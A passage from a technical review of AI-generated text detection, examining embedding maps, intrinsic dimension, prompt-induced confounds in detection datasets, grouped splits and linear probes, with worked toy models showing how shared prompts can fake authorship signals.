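Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, gave people and GPT-4o the same instruction, which removes one confound. The task ran for 25 rounds on grids of 25 positions. In each round, a person or GPT-4o at each position picked a story from a neighbouring position and elaborated on it. Each person took part only once. All the grids started from the same short story, in which a man called John thinks he has lost his key and finds that his cat has been playing with it. One grid had only people, one had only GPT-4o, and one had an equal mix.

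The researchers embedded all the stories with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a frozen sentence encoder, and drew a UMAP plot. The human-only and AI-only stories formed distinct clusters, with stories from the mixed grid in between. Word clouds for the clusters suggest that they separated by topic, since the human stories still featured John and his key, while GPT-4o's had shifted to the universe and the cosmos.

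The clusters largely follow theme. The difference in theme is real, since people and GPT-4o had the same prompt and GPT-4o moved away from the original story. But the map is not evidence that the embeddings would recognise GPT-4o's writing on another subject, and a person's story about the cosmos would probably appear near GPT-4o's. The stories in a grid also descend from one another, so an early turn towards space could spread to many later stories. The plot therefore has far fewer independent examples than points.

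### Does machine text occupy a narrower region?

Some researchers claim that machine texts resemble one another and fill a compact region, while human texts are scattered widely around it.

Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Human Texts Are Outliers*, built a detector on this idea. Ordinary classifiers learn a boundary between two classes, which assumes that the human training texts represent human writing in general. Zeng and colleagues instead model only machine text and treat anything unusual as human. In one version, they train an encoder $\phi$ to bring the embeddings of $N$ machine texts close to a fixed centre $c$ by minimising

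$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \phi(x_i) - c \rVert^2.$$

The further a new text lies from the centre, the more likely it is to be human. The full system adds a contrastive loss, which uses the labels to push human and machine texts apart. On a collection with 27 generators and ten domains, the system reached an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.890 for an ordinary classifier. Its AUROC was 0.979 on unseen domains and 0.934 on unseen generators.

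As evidence for the premise, the paper reports average cosine distances (1 minus the cosine similarity) of 0.30 between two machine texts, 0.47 between two human texts and 1.60 between a human text and a machine text. The encoder was RoBERTa "pretrained with contrastive loss", and the paper does not say whether that training used the human and machine labels.

The reported distances suggest that the encoder had already been trained to separate human from machine text. If every embedding has length 1, the average cosine similarity within a group is the squared length of the group's average vector, and the average similarity between two groups is the dot product of their average vectors. The distances therefore imply average vectors of length 0.84 for machine text and 0.72 for human text, with a dot product of −0.60. Vectors of those lengths cannot have a dot product below −0.61, so the two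 averages point in nearly opposite directions, about 177 degrees apart. Training that pushes two labelled classes apart produces this arrangement, which would be surprising in a frozen encoder. The distances are therefore weak evidence about how the texts were spread before training.

Zeng and colleagues ran a better test by swapping the roles of human and machine text. They trained the system without the contrastive loss, once with machine texts gathered around the centre and once with human texts. The AUROC was 0.938 with machine texts at the centre and 0.696 with human texts, so machine text was easier to enclose in this collection. The paper also proves that a classifier can be nearly optimal on a narrow sample of human text and much worse on human text in general. But the proof uses no property specific to human writing, so the same argument would apply to a classifier trained on too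 few generators.

Whether human or machine text looks like the outlier can also depend on how much of each the sample contains. When Vargas and colleagues mixed a few Llama answers into many human answers from Stack Exchange, the machine answers were the outliers, though only along minor PCA directions such as the 11th and 20th.

Fiction provides a more direct comparison. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Each story's vector consists of Gemini 3 Flash's answers to 304 questions about it, such as how often the narrative jumps in time or how openly it states its moral, rather than an embedding.

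A classifier using only narrative features, and no style features, reached an F1 of 93.2 out of 100, averaged over the human and machine classes. Human stories were about a fifth more spread out than those of the average model, lying 33.2 units on average from the centre of their group compared with 27.4. Pooling the five models' stories would barely change this difference, because the models' centres were only 4.3 units apart on average.

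The distance from the human centre to a model's centre averaged 6.6, which is small compared with the spread within each group. By a rough calculation, a typical human story is only about 2% further from a model's centre than from the human one. Russell and colleagues also published a map on which human stories occupy a clearly distinct region, but its axes are linear discriminants fitted to the source labels, so it belongs with the maps of fine-tuned embeddings.

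They also measured how rare each story was by its distance to its 25 nearest neighbours. Human stories had an average rarity percentile of 0.71, and machine stories 0.49. But the corpus has five machine stories for every human one, so if the neighbours come from the whole corpus, machine stories would tend to have closer neighbours for that reason alone. The distances from the centre don't have this problem, so they are the stronger evidence.

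Some comparisons have found AI text more varied than human text. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) used document embeddings to compare AI-generated fiction with high-status human novels and found the AI fiction less homogeneous. The AI texts also kept the differences between genres, and their overall vocabulary distinguished them only weakly from the human texts. In the story-grid experiment, Shiiku and colleagues measured diversity by how little the stories' vocabulary overlapped, giving more weight to rarer words. GPT-4o's stories scored 0.880 and the human stories 0.823, but GPT-4o's diversity fell over the rounds, and by the end the mixed grid was the most diverse.

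Most earlier work that Wilkens reviews found machine writing more uniform than human writing. In 2024, for example, Walsh and colleagues compared 5,760 GPT poems with 3,874 human ones and found that the GPT poems favoured rhyme, quatrains and a narrow vocabulary.

The choice of human texts probably explains part of the disagreement. StoryScope's human stories come from thousands of published works, while high-status novels are a much more selective group. In the grid experiment, the people stayed close to a story about a lost key, which made their texts alike. Prompts also matter. Wilkens's experiments used invented author biographies, which encourage varied writing, while StoryScope gave each model one plain prompt per story. A finding that machine text is narrower therefore applies to the prompts and human texts used, not to language models in general.

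### Intrinsic dimension within one document

A related method measures narrowness within a single text. An encoder gives each token a vector, so one document is a cloud of several hundred points in a space with, say, 768 dimensions. The number of dimensions the cloud effectively fills, called its intrinsic dimension, may be far smaller, just as a crumpled sheet of paper is two-dimensional although it sits in a three-dimensional room.

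Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, estimated it from how the points connect. The method picks $n$ of the token vectors and joins them with the shortest possible network of straight lines. The total length $L(n)$ grows with the number of points at a rate that depends on the intrinsic dimension $d$:

$$L(n) \propto n^{(d-1)/d}.$$

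For points spread along a line, $d$ is 1 and the network's length hardly grows as points are added. For points on a flat sheet, $d$ is 2 and four times as many points make the network twice as long. Measuring the length for several values of $n$ gives the growth rate, which determines $d$.

Tulchinskii and colleagues reported an average intrinsic dimension of about 9 for human text in several languages with alphabets, and about 1.5 less for machine text. That difference is hard to detect in one document because, by the formula, quadrupling the number of points makes the network 3.43 times as long when $d$ is 9 and 3.32 times as long when $d$ is 7.5, a gap of about 3%. The growth rate is also harder to estimate for short texts, which have few tokens. Intrinsic dimension scored poorly when Quaremba and colleagues used it as a baseline for their linear probes.

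## How the prompts behind a dataset can create the clusters

Researchers usually produce the machine texts in a dataset by running a few prompts hundreds or thousands of times each, while the human texts tend to come from many people writing about many subjects. A classifier or map that separates the two sets may only be separating texts that share a prompt from texts that don't, and it could do that even if people and language models wrote in exactly the same way.

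Biologists call this problem batch effects. Samples processed on different machines or with different reagent lots differ for technical reasons. If one machine processed most of the patients' samples and another processed most of the healthy people's, a classifier can score well by recognising the machine. Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, studied how far this distorts cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train on most of the data and test on the rest. *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* advises testing on new batches instead of merging batches and splitting them at random.

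Vargas and colleagues compare the differences between their text sources to batch effects. In one test, they embedded Spanish and Russian news articles, which separated by language. When they machine-translated the Russian articles into Spanish, the two groups still separated, partly because the Russian economics articles discussed the rouble and the Spanish ones the euro.

### What a prompt leaves in the text

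*Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) divides a prompt into the task (such as a question-and-answer format), any extra instruction about tone or persona, and the content (such as the question). Most detection datasets vary only the content. Ten thousand answers to different questions can therefore come from one template, which for this purpose counts as a single prompt.

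Words from a prompt template can end up in the output. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for bibliographic tasks, consists of machine-written documents that stand in for real ones. Its prompts named the topics that each document should cover, and the topic words leaked into the documents. Telling the model to develop the subject without using the topic words as labels cut the leak from 82.2% to 4.4% for one generator and from 61.5% to 23.1% for another. However, a judge that did not know which prompt had produced each document found that coverage of the assigned topics fell by 11.7 percentage points. The released version kept the original prompt.

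*Stylometry Analysis of Human and Machine Text for Academic Integrity* (2026) compared one set of human texts with machine texts from two prompts, a normal one and a strict one. The classifiers scored lower on machine text than on human text, and the gap was wider with the strict prompt. The human texts were the same both times, so the prompt accounts for the change.

*TextMachina* (2024), a tool for building detection datasets, lists other ways the human and generated texts in a dataset can differ. They may cover different topics, as when people review hotels and the model reviews cars. They can also differ when the model continues the opening of a human text. The model returns only the continuation, so only the human texts include openings unless someone removes them.

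### A model with no authorship effect

A small model shows how far this can go. Suppose that a text's embedding is the sum of two random parts,

$$x = u_{\text{prompt}} + \varepsilon.$$

The offset $u$ is the same for every text from one prompt and represents what those texts share, such as topic, template, format and length. The noise $\varepsilon$ is different for each text. In each of the embedding's 384 dimensions, the offset comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.02, and the noise from one with standard deviation 0.03. For a human text, the "prompt" is the essay question, forum or other source. The formula has no term for who wrote the text.

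Suppose all the human texts come from one prompt and all the machine texts from another. In each dimension, the difference between the two offsets has variance 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008. Summed over 384 dimensions, the expected squared distance between the two centres is 0.307, so they lie about 0.55 apart. Along the line that joins the centres, texts vary around their own centre with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the centres are about 18 standard deviations apart.

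A random split puts texts from both prompts into both the training and test sets. The classifier finds the line between the centres, and its AUROC on the test texts is 1 to many decimal places.

The next step is to test the trained classifier on texts from a new human prompt and a new machine prompt. The new offsets are unrelated to the old line, so either prompt is equally likely to get the higher scores, and the AUROC is 0.5 on average. A single trial seldom gives a value close to 0.5, because the new prompts have offsets of their own. The AUROC falls below 0.25 or above 0.75 in about a third of trials, and exceeds 0.8 in about one in ten. A researcher who tests on only one new pair of prompts can therefore get a high AUROC from a classifier that has learned nothing about authorship.

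The map of this data set would look convincing too. Two texts from the same prompt are about 0.83 apart, and two texts from different prompts about 1.00, which gives a silhouette score of 0.17. The first PCA direction separates the classes and accounts for roughly 18% of the variance. These clusters exist in the embeddings, unlike the false clusters that t-SNE can draw from structureless data. They still appear with new random starts, with other perplexities and when distances are measured in the full space, but they have nothing to do with authorship.

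A more typical data set has one prompt for all the machine texts and a different topic for every human text. The machine texts are then about 0.83 apart, while human texts are about 1.00 from each other and from the machine texts. The machine texts therefore form a compact group with human texts scattered around it. Some researchers attribute this pattern to language models in general, but here it comes entirely from how the data was collected.

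The numbers are invented, and real prompt offsets are probably concentrated in fewer than 384 directions. The argument still holds as long as texts from one prompt share something that other texts lack.

### Counting prompts instead of texts

With $K$ prompts in each class, the offsets partly cancel when averaged. The expected gap between the two class centres becomes

$$\text{gap} \approx \sqrt{384 \cdot \frac{2 \times 0.02^2}{K}} \approx \frac{0.55}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

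Halving the gap takes four times as many prompts. The number of texts per prompt does not appear in the formula because extra texts average away only the noise, which is already negligible with a few hundred texts. In this model, three prompts with 1,000 texts each give about as precise an estimate of a class's centre as ten texts from ten different prompts. The effective sample size for comparing the classes is close to the number of prompts.

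For several values of $K$, the table gives the gap and the AUROC on a random split for linear discriminant analysis trained on very many texts per prompt. On new prompts, the average AUROC is 0.5 in every row.

| Prompts per class | Gap between class centres | Gap in noise deviations | AUROC, random split | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 18 | 1.00 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 11 | 1.00 | 1/20 |
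| 5 | 0.25 | 8 | 1.00 | 1/252 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 6 | 1.00 | 1/184,756 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.88 | negligible |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.64 | negligible |

With 100 prompts per class and no authorship signal, a random split still gives an AUROC of 0.88. A flat boundary in 384 dimensions can put up to 385 prompt centres on any chosen combination of sides, so a linear probe can memorise the class of each prompt even when there are enough prompts to bring the class averages close together. As prompts are added, a t-SNE map becomes less misleading sooner than a random-split score does.

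The last column concerns permutation tests, in which a researcher shuffles the human and machine labels many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that separate the data at least as well as the real labels do. If the researcher shuffles labels text by text, texts from the same batch can get different labels, and hardly any shuffle will match the real separation. The p-value is then tiny even in the model, where authorship has no effect.

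The shuffle has to move whole prompts. With three prompts per class there are six prompts, and the number of ways to label three of them "machine" is

$$\binom{6}{3} = 20.$$

The real labelling is one of the 20 possible labellings. Even if it separates the classes better than the other 19, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, and adding more texts from the same six prompts would not lower it. If the measure is the distance between the class centres, the lowest possible p-value is 2/20, because swapping the two labels everywhere leaves the distance unchanged. With four prompts per class, the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 1/70.

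### The Erdős Institute essays

Jeffs, Koganemaru and colleagues ran into this problem with real embeddings in *What the text?*, a 2024 student project at the Erdős Institute, a data science training programme. They drew 10,000 human and 10,000 machine texts from each of four public collections. The machine texts were product reviews by GPT-2, Wikipedia introductions by a version of GPT-3, news articles by the generator Grover, and student essays by various models. They embedded the texts with a Sentence-BERT model and trained standard classifiers on the embeddings, including XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

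The classifiers were more than 95% accurate on the essays, which made the team suspicious. They found that the collection reused a small set of prompts. The models' outputs were repetitive and formed artificial clusters in the embedding space, and essays from the same prompts appeared in both the training and validation data.

On the three collections that remained after the essays were dropped, a linear classifier on frozen embeddings was 69% accurate. XGBoost's accuracy ranged from 50% to 75% depending on its settings, and fine-tuning the whole encoder gave 92% on the final test texts.

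The fall from 95% to 69% does not measure the size of the prompt effect, because the three remaining collections also differ from the essays in domain and generator, and a different classifier produced the 95%. Jeffs and colleagues could have measured the effect by splitting the essays by prompt and training again, but they report no such test. They also don't report holding out prompts from the other collections, so some of the fine-tuned model's 92% may also come from quirks in how those collections were made.

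A later study, *AI Generated Text Detection* (Amangeldi, Alikhanov and colleagues, 2026), combined the same essay collection, DAIGT v2, with HC3, a public collection of answers by people and ChatGPT to the same questions. When the researchers split the data at random, the classifiers learned the vocabulary of each topic. The researchers judged even the score of logistic regression on word counts too optimistic, but they do not report that score.

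They switched to a grouped split, which assigns whole groups of related texts, instead of single texts, to the training or test data. *CHiPS* (2026), a study that identifies the authors of Romanian texts, writes the condition as

$$G_{\text{train}} \cap G_{\text{test}} = \emptyset,$$

meaning that no group appears on both sides. It cuts long works into fragments only after assigning each work to a side, so that two fragments of one work cannot end up on opposite sides.

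Amangeldi and colleagues split their data by topic, training on five large topics, choosing settings on eight others and testing on seven more. Logistic regression was 99.2% accurate on its training texts and 82.9% on the new topics. Humans wrote 73% of the test texts, so a detector that labeled every text human would have been 73% accurate. About a third of the texts that logistic regression flagged as AI-generated were human. DistilBERT, a small fine-tuned encoder, was 88.1% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.96.

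DistilBERT had scored about 95.3% on the validation topics, which were also absent from its training data. Choosing settings on those topics could explain a little of the seven-point difference, but a gap that large suggests that the result depends heavily on which few topics a researcher holds out. The scores of the model above also vary widely from one held-out pair of prompts to the next.

### Detectors that learned the prompt

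*Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (2024) reviews the datasets used in detection competitions and examines whether poor evaluation data explains scores as high as 99.9%, since detectors often do much worse in practice. Prompts are one plausible cause, and two studies isolate their effect by keeping the rest of the dataset fixed.

Park and colleagues tested a RoBERTa classifier that other researchers had fine-tuned on HC3, a dataset in which people and ChatGPT answer the same questions. Topic therefore cannot separate the classes, but the machine answers reflect a narrow choice of prompts. The classifier's AUROC was 0.98 on ordinary answers by a June 2023 version of ChatGPT to questions from a plain-language explanation forum. It fell to 0.62 when Park and colleagues kept the same questions and ChatGPT version but added instructions that changed the style of the answers.

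The drop could mean that the classifier had learned features of one prompt, or that the new instructions made ChatGPT's writing more human in general. Park and colleagues also scored the texts with a detector that uses language-model perplexity and wasn't trained on HC3. On texts from a March 2023 version of ChatGPT, its performance fell less than the classifier's, which fits the first explanation. But on texts from the June version it fell from 0.97 to 0.56, so the instructions had changed more than just the features the classifier relied on.

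The retraining experiment is better evidence. It used 2,000 new questions, each with a human answer, an answer from the ordinary prompt and an answer from a second prompt. After further training on all three kinds of answer, the classifier's AUROC rose in all 36 combinations of ChatGPT version, text collection and method of producing the machine text. Some of that gain came simply from more training.

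To find out what the second prompt contributed, they also trained detectors on the same number of texts but left out the machine answers to one of the prompts. For the March version, each detector was weakest on the prompt missing from its training data. The detector trained only on the ordinary prompt gave texts from the second prompt an average 26% chance of being human, compared with 2% for a detector trained on both. The detector trained only on the second prompt gave ordinary answers a 12% chance, compared with less than 1% for the detector trained on both.

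Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, found a smaller effect in a larger experiment. They took 3,000 human texts from each of four domains: scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven open models wrote a counterpart to each text using each of six prompt styles, for a total of 504,000 machine texts. Each prompt supplied the title, question or summary of the human text, and most also gave a target length. The researchers removed stock openings such as "Certainly!", bullet points and other formatting from the output. They fine-tuned detectors for every combination of generator, domain and prompt style, then changed one factor at a time.

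Detectors were nearly perfect when tested under the conditions they were trained on. Changing the prompt style usually lowered accuracy only slightly, except for the style that showed the model three human texts as examples. Accuracy was 80–89% when detectors were trained on other styles and tested on this one, or the reverse. Changing the generator lowered accuracy in some pairings, such as training on the Qwen models and testing on Llama. Changing the domain lowered it the most, to as little as 57% for detectors trained on abstracts and tested on news.

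Some of the signal in real machine text therefore survives a change of instructions, and the model with no authorship effect is a worst case. But the experiment probably understates the effect of prompts in ordinary datasets. One of the six styles only added "let's think step by step" to the basic prompt, and another revised the basic prompt's output. The cleaning also removed formatting, which is one of the easiest things for a prompt to change. The human texts came from the same domain in training and testing, so the comparison leaves out any confound on the human side.

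Xia and colleagues also measured how 80 linguistic features, such as verb tense and pronoun use, changed between training and test data. Across all the prompt comparisons, no feature's change had a correlation above about 0.12 with accuracy. The correlation could be much stronger within a single combination of generator and domain. For product reviews by Llama, it was above 0.7 for the number of short sentences. A prompt's effect on a detector seems to depend on the generator and domain, which makes it hard to correct for with a general rule.

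### When topic hides authorship

The opposite error is to conclude from a map without a gap that the texts are indistinguishable. Suppose the same model has five topics, and both people and a language model write about each one. This time authorship moves every machine text 0.06 in one fixed direction, which is twice the noise deviation.

On a given topic, a human text and a machine text are only about 0.3% further apart than two human texts. Texts on different topics are about 20% further apart. A t-SNE map shows five clusters, one for each topic, with human and machine texts mixed inside each. The silhouette score for authorship is 0.002, compared with 0.17 in the data set that had no authorship effect. Yet a linear probe trained on enough texts would separate human from machine texts on a sixth topic with an AUROC of about 0.92.

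Vargas and colleagues found much the same pattern in abstracts from five scientific fields. The leading PCA directions corresponded to the field, although a linear classifier could tell human and machine abstracts apart.

Subtracting each topic's average embedding from the embeddings of its texts before plotting removes the differences between topic averages. This works only if every topic has human and machine texts in the same proportion. If each class had its own single prompt, the subtraction would remove any real authorship signal along with the prompt's effect.

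### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to give people and models the same prompts. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for testing detectors, does something close to this. For each human text, it extracts the topic and asks each generator for an original text on it. A fixed, minimal system prompt limits formatting quirks, and the request rules out headings and bullet points. Matching topics this way prevents a classifier from using topic to separate human and model texts. But the prompt template is still a difference between them, as it was with HC3's matched questions, because the people who wrote the human texts never saw it.

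In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) combined matched texts with a grouped split, treating each human original and the machine texts based on it as one group. The texts were German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Linear probes on the hidden states of open models, tested on unseen groups, reached AUROCs equivalent to about 0.83 for the chats, 0.97 for the newspaper segments and above 0.99 for the summaries. When he shuffled the labels within groups, the average was 0.50, as expected if the procedure leaks nothing.

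Topic cannot explain those scores. But in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, a probe trained on the newspaper segments tended to rank the human text in the chats as more machine-like than the machine text, with an AUROC of about 0.37. Holding out groups within a single collection could not have revealed this reversal.

Using many prompts also helps, provided that their templates vary as well as their content. *SENTRA* (2025) notes that the templates in many benchmarks vary far less than the prompts a deployed detector is likely to encounter. The gap between class averages shrinks slowly, with the square root of the number of prompts. Fifty rewordings of one instruction probably share most of their offset, so they may reduce the gap little more than one prompt would.

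A fair test holds out some of the prompts, however many there are. In a leave-one-prompt-out test, a researcher trains the classifier on texts from all the prompts but one, tests it on texts from the remaining prompt, and repeats this for each prompt. The researcher also needs to hold out human texts by assignment, forum or publication. With few prompts, the spread of the results is as informative as their average.

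*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which assembled collections of homepages, captions and fiction, recommends assigning each group to a side of the split with a fixed formula applied to its identifier, because a random shuffle can reassign groups without warning when the collection grows. It also recommends treating topic balancing and leakage prevention as separate tasks. Balancing removed the topic confound from the homepages, but copies of the same snapshot still leaked across the split, and the AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.75 in a cleaner estimate.

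A grouped split cannot reveal a difference between human and AI texts that runs through every group. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained RoBERTa on collections of scientific abstracts in which the human texts kept the line breaks of their source files. Keeping near-duplicate texts on the same side of the split lowered F1 by only 0.005 on average, and the detector still scored at least 0.995 on the abstracts. On four collections without the formatting difference it scored 0.333, the score a detector gets on a balanced test set by giving every text the same label.

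Removing the formatting differences before training raised that average to 0.652. DeBERTa-v3 showed no such dependence, because its tokenizer discards line breaks before the text reaches the network. A dataset can therefore contain a confound that only some encoders detect. Formatting also mattered for the captions in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, where normalising the presentation of both classes lowered the AUROC of a probe on embeddings from 0.996 to 0.730.

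Colouring the map by prompt takes a few minutes and would probably have exposed the problem with the Erdős Institute essays. If the machine texts form one cluster per prompt, the clusters reflect the prompts. The human texts should be coloured by source too, since texts from different human sources can also form separate clusters. The check doesn't help when each class has only one prompt, because the colours then match the labels exactly. It also requires a record of the prompts, which may be missing from the many public collections that mix texts from several contributors.

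Permuting labels by prompt gives a p-value for the same comparison. If people and the model answered the same prompts, the researcher swaps the labels of the human and machine batches within each prompt. With $K$ shared prompts there are $2^K$ possible arrangements, so a one-sided p-value below 0.05 requires at least five prompts, for which the smallest possible value is 1/32. If one template produced all the machine texts, the p-value can still be very small because the template affects every machine batch, and swapping the labels doesn't change the texts.

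## Classifiers tested on unseen models and unseen kinds of text

Even with a grouped split, the training and test texts come from one collection, while detectors in use face newer generators and kinds of text that their developers never collected. Researchers simulate this by training a classifier on one generator or domain and testing it on another. Scores usually fall, and the important questions are how much separation remains and whether it comes from machine authorship or from something else that the two data sets share.

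### Five generators and one small encoder

Baidya and colleagues tested transfer between generators using frozen 384-number sentence embeddings. Five open models each wrote 200 answers to questions from HC3, the collection that pairs human answers with ChatGPT's. The researchers trained three classifiers on one generator's answers at a time and tested them on all five generators. They published these results for HC3:

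| Classifier | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | TinyLlama-1.1B | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.976 |
| Support vector machine | TinyLlama-1.1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.844 |
| Support vector machine | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-13B | 0.992 |
| Support vector machine | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.818 |
| Support vector machine | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.941 |
| Random forest | TinyLlama-1.1B | TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.000 |
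| Random forest | TinyLlama-1.1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.812 |
| Random forest | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.755 |
| Logistic regression | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.760 |
| Logistic regression | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 |

AUROC was at least 0.976 when classifiers were tested on the generator they were trained on, and between 0.755 and 0.941 when they were tested on a different one. Classifiers transferred best between the two Qwen models. They transferred much less well between the two Llama generations, so a shared developer doesn't guarantee good transfer. The possible overlap between training and test texts mentioned earlier may exaggerate the drop.

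More training data seems to help. Baidya and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on about 37,000 HC3 texts, half of them by ChatGPT. Its AUROC was 0.976 to 0.993 on answers to HC3 questions by the five unseen generators. Changing the kind of question as well lowered its AUROC more, to 0.858 on Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to questions from the Reddit explanation forum.

The paper concludes that classifiers on sentence embeddings handle a change of domain better than fine-tuned encoders do, because their scores on HC3 and on the forum questions differed by less than 0.03 on average. But this experiment varied the generator and kept the collection fixed. The similar scores show that the method works about equally well on each collection, and give little evidence of whether a classifier trained on one would work on the other.

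Baidya and colleagues found that detectors trained on ChatGPT text tended to do better on generators whose embeddings lay further from ChatGPT's, the opposite of what they had expected. The tendency appeared with all three distance measures they tried, although only one of the six correlations was statistically significant. The Qwen models lay closest to ChatGPT and caused the largest drops in detector performance. A likely reason is that distance ignores direction, so a generator can lie far from ChatGPT on the side facing away from human text, where a detector catches it easily.

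### Linear probes on hidden states

Quaremba and colleagues report much better transfer using the hidden states of Llama-3-8B. They trained two probes. The layer-averaged probe, described earlier, scores a text at every layer and averages the scores. The concatenated probe joins the 100 principal components from each of the 32 layers into a list of 3,200 numbers and fits a single logistic regression to it.

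They tested both on four public benchmarks, each with four subsets. For every subset, they sampled 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts, half human-written and half machine-generated. The sixteen rival detectors were eight that need no labelled texts, such as word-probability detectors, and eight that rely on training, such as a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa.

In the transfer tests, classifiers were trained on one subset and tested on the other three in the same benchmark. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four subsets of each benchmark. For the last column, the best rival was chosen separately for each subset.

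| Benchmark | What differs between subsets | Layer-averaged probe, familiar subset | Layer-averaged probe, unseen subset | Best trained rival, unseen subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | Domain | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.921 |
| MultiSocial | Language | 0.939 | 0.895 | 0.847 |
| RAID | Generator | 0.988 | 0.970 | 0.947 |
| TSM | Writing task | 0.947 | 0.892 | 0.788 |

The paper highlights a gain of 11 AUROC points (0.11) on unseen settings, which is close to the largest gain on any subset. Averaged over all sixteen subsets, the layer-averaged probe beat the best competing trained detector by 5.7 points. The concatenated probe did almost as well on familiar data but transferred less reliably, and it scored below the best competing detector on DetectRL's news subset and MultiSocial's Chinese subset.

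TSM consists of Wikipedia editing tasks, and its paragraph-extension subset mixes human and machine text. On that subset, the probe's AUROC was 0.942 on data like its training data, nearly 0.19 above the best competing detector. It fell to 0.809 when the probe was trained on texts from other tasks.

The transfer comparison leaves out detectors that need no training, although a change of training data cannot hurt them. Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two language models, is the strongest of these on most subsets. The transferred probe beat it on 15 of the 16 subsets. The exception was the text by Cohere's model in RAID, where Binoculars scored 0.931 and the probe 0.927.

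In tests on one subset from each benchmark, both probes came close to their best scores with 10 to 100 training texts. The PCA step had used the full training set, but leaving it out gave nearly identical results. The training and test texts came from the same subset, so these results show how few texts a probe needs when the data is familiar. If the subset contains a confound, a hundred texts may be enough for the probe to learn it.

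More strongly nonlinear classifiers did worse, so Quaremba and colleagues conclude that the boundary between human and machine text is mostly flat. But a nonlinear network can also draw a flat boundary, so its lower scores probably mean it overfitted the training texts. The result is a good reason to use a linear probe, but weaker evidence about the boundary's true shape.

The probe worked poorly when it used only the first layer, since the last token has gathered little information about the text at that point. Scores on unseen subsets rose until about layer 10, then stayed level and dropped somewhat in the final layers. On DetectRL's scientific abstracts, the AUROC was 0.85 with 25 characters of text and 0.97 with 125.

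Probe scores also rose with the amount of AI editing in a human text, although the training labels were only "human" and "machine". In a small test with 200 texts, the researchers used two score thresholds to separate human, AI-edited and machine text. The layer-averaged probe was 85% accurate, compared with 65% for RoBERTa.

### Entropy, rank and dimension

Quaremba and colleagues measured how widely the hidden states of each kind of text are spread to explain why a flat boundary works. Their first three measures start from the share $p_i$ of the total variation along each principal direction $i$, though each defines the share slightly differently.

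$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \text{effective rank} = e^{\text{entropy}}, \qquad \text{anisotropy} = \max_i p_i$$

If four directions each account for a quarter of the variation, the effective rank is 4 and the anisotropy is 0.25. If one direction accounts for 85% and the other three for 5% each, the effective rank falls to about 1.8 and the anisotropy rises to 0.85. The fourth measure is intrinsic dimension, but here each point in the cloud is a whole document instead of a token.

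In Wikipedia texts, machine text had lower entropy, effective rank and intrinsic dimension than human text, and higher anisotropy, in most of the middle and later layers. The same pattern appeared in other domains and benchmarks, though the differences were sometimes smaller in data that included text from several generators or deliberately disguised machine text.

Quaremba and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation for why linear detectors work. It is incomplete, because a linear detector needs the clouds of human and machine text to have different centres, and none of the four measures compares their positions. A small ball at the centre of a large ball is more compact, for example, but no flat boundary can separate the two. Reusing a few prompts would also make machine text look compact, and smaller gaps in more varied data would be expected if reuse accounts for part of the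 effect.

### Whether training and test texts shared prompts

Quaremba and colleagues describe drawing their training and test texts at random from each benchmark, and they don't mention grouping texts by prompt or source. Machine texts from the same template could therefore appear in both the training and test sets, and a human text could be in one set while a machine text based on it is in the other. The near-perfect scores on familiar subsets may partly reflect prompt effects that a grouped split would remove.

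The transfer tests rule out some of these effects, but each test uses a single benchmark. The four RAID subsets have different generators but share the same mix of domains and disguise methods. All the TSM texts come from Wikipedia. DetectRL's subsets differ in domain, which is a harder test, but the same generators wrote their machine texts and the same attacks altered them. If a benchmark's creators had cleaned human and machine texts differently, a probe could learn that difference on one subset and use it on the next. The layer-averaged probe's AUROC of 1.0000 on all four familiar DetectRL subsets, despite the disguised texts, is a reason to check for such an artefact.

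Training the probes on one benchmark and scoring them on another would be a more informative test. To compare benchmarks, Quaremba and colleagues report only how similar the probes' directions are.

### One shared direction, or several

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. Quaremba and colleagues compared these directions at layer 16 for all sixteen subsets and found high cosine similarity within a benchmark and moderate similarity between benchmarks. They conclude that the probes recover a shared machine-text direction, which explains why the probes transfer.

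Laubrock, by contrast, concludes from three German corpora that no single authorship direction holds across text types. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the direction that separated human from machine newspaper text was slightly opposed to the one for chat messages, with a cosine of about −0.2.

A simple formula shows what these cosines imply. Suppose texts scatter equally in every direction, and the two classes in a new collection lie $d'$ standard deviations apart. A probe whose direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the best one for that collection then has

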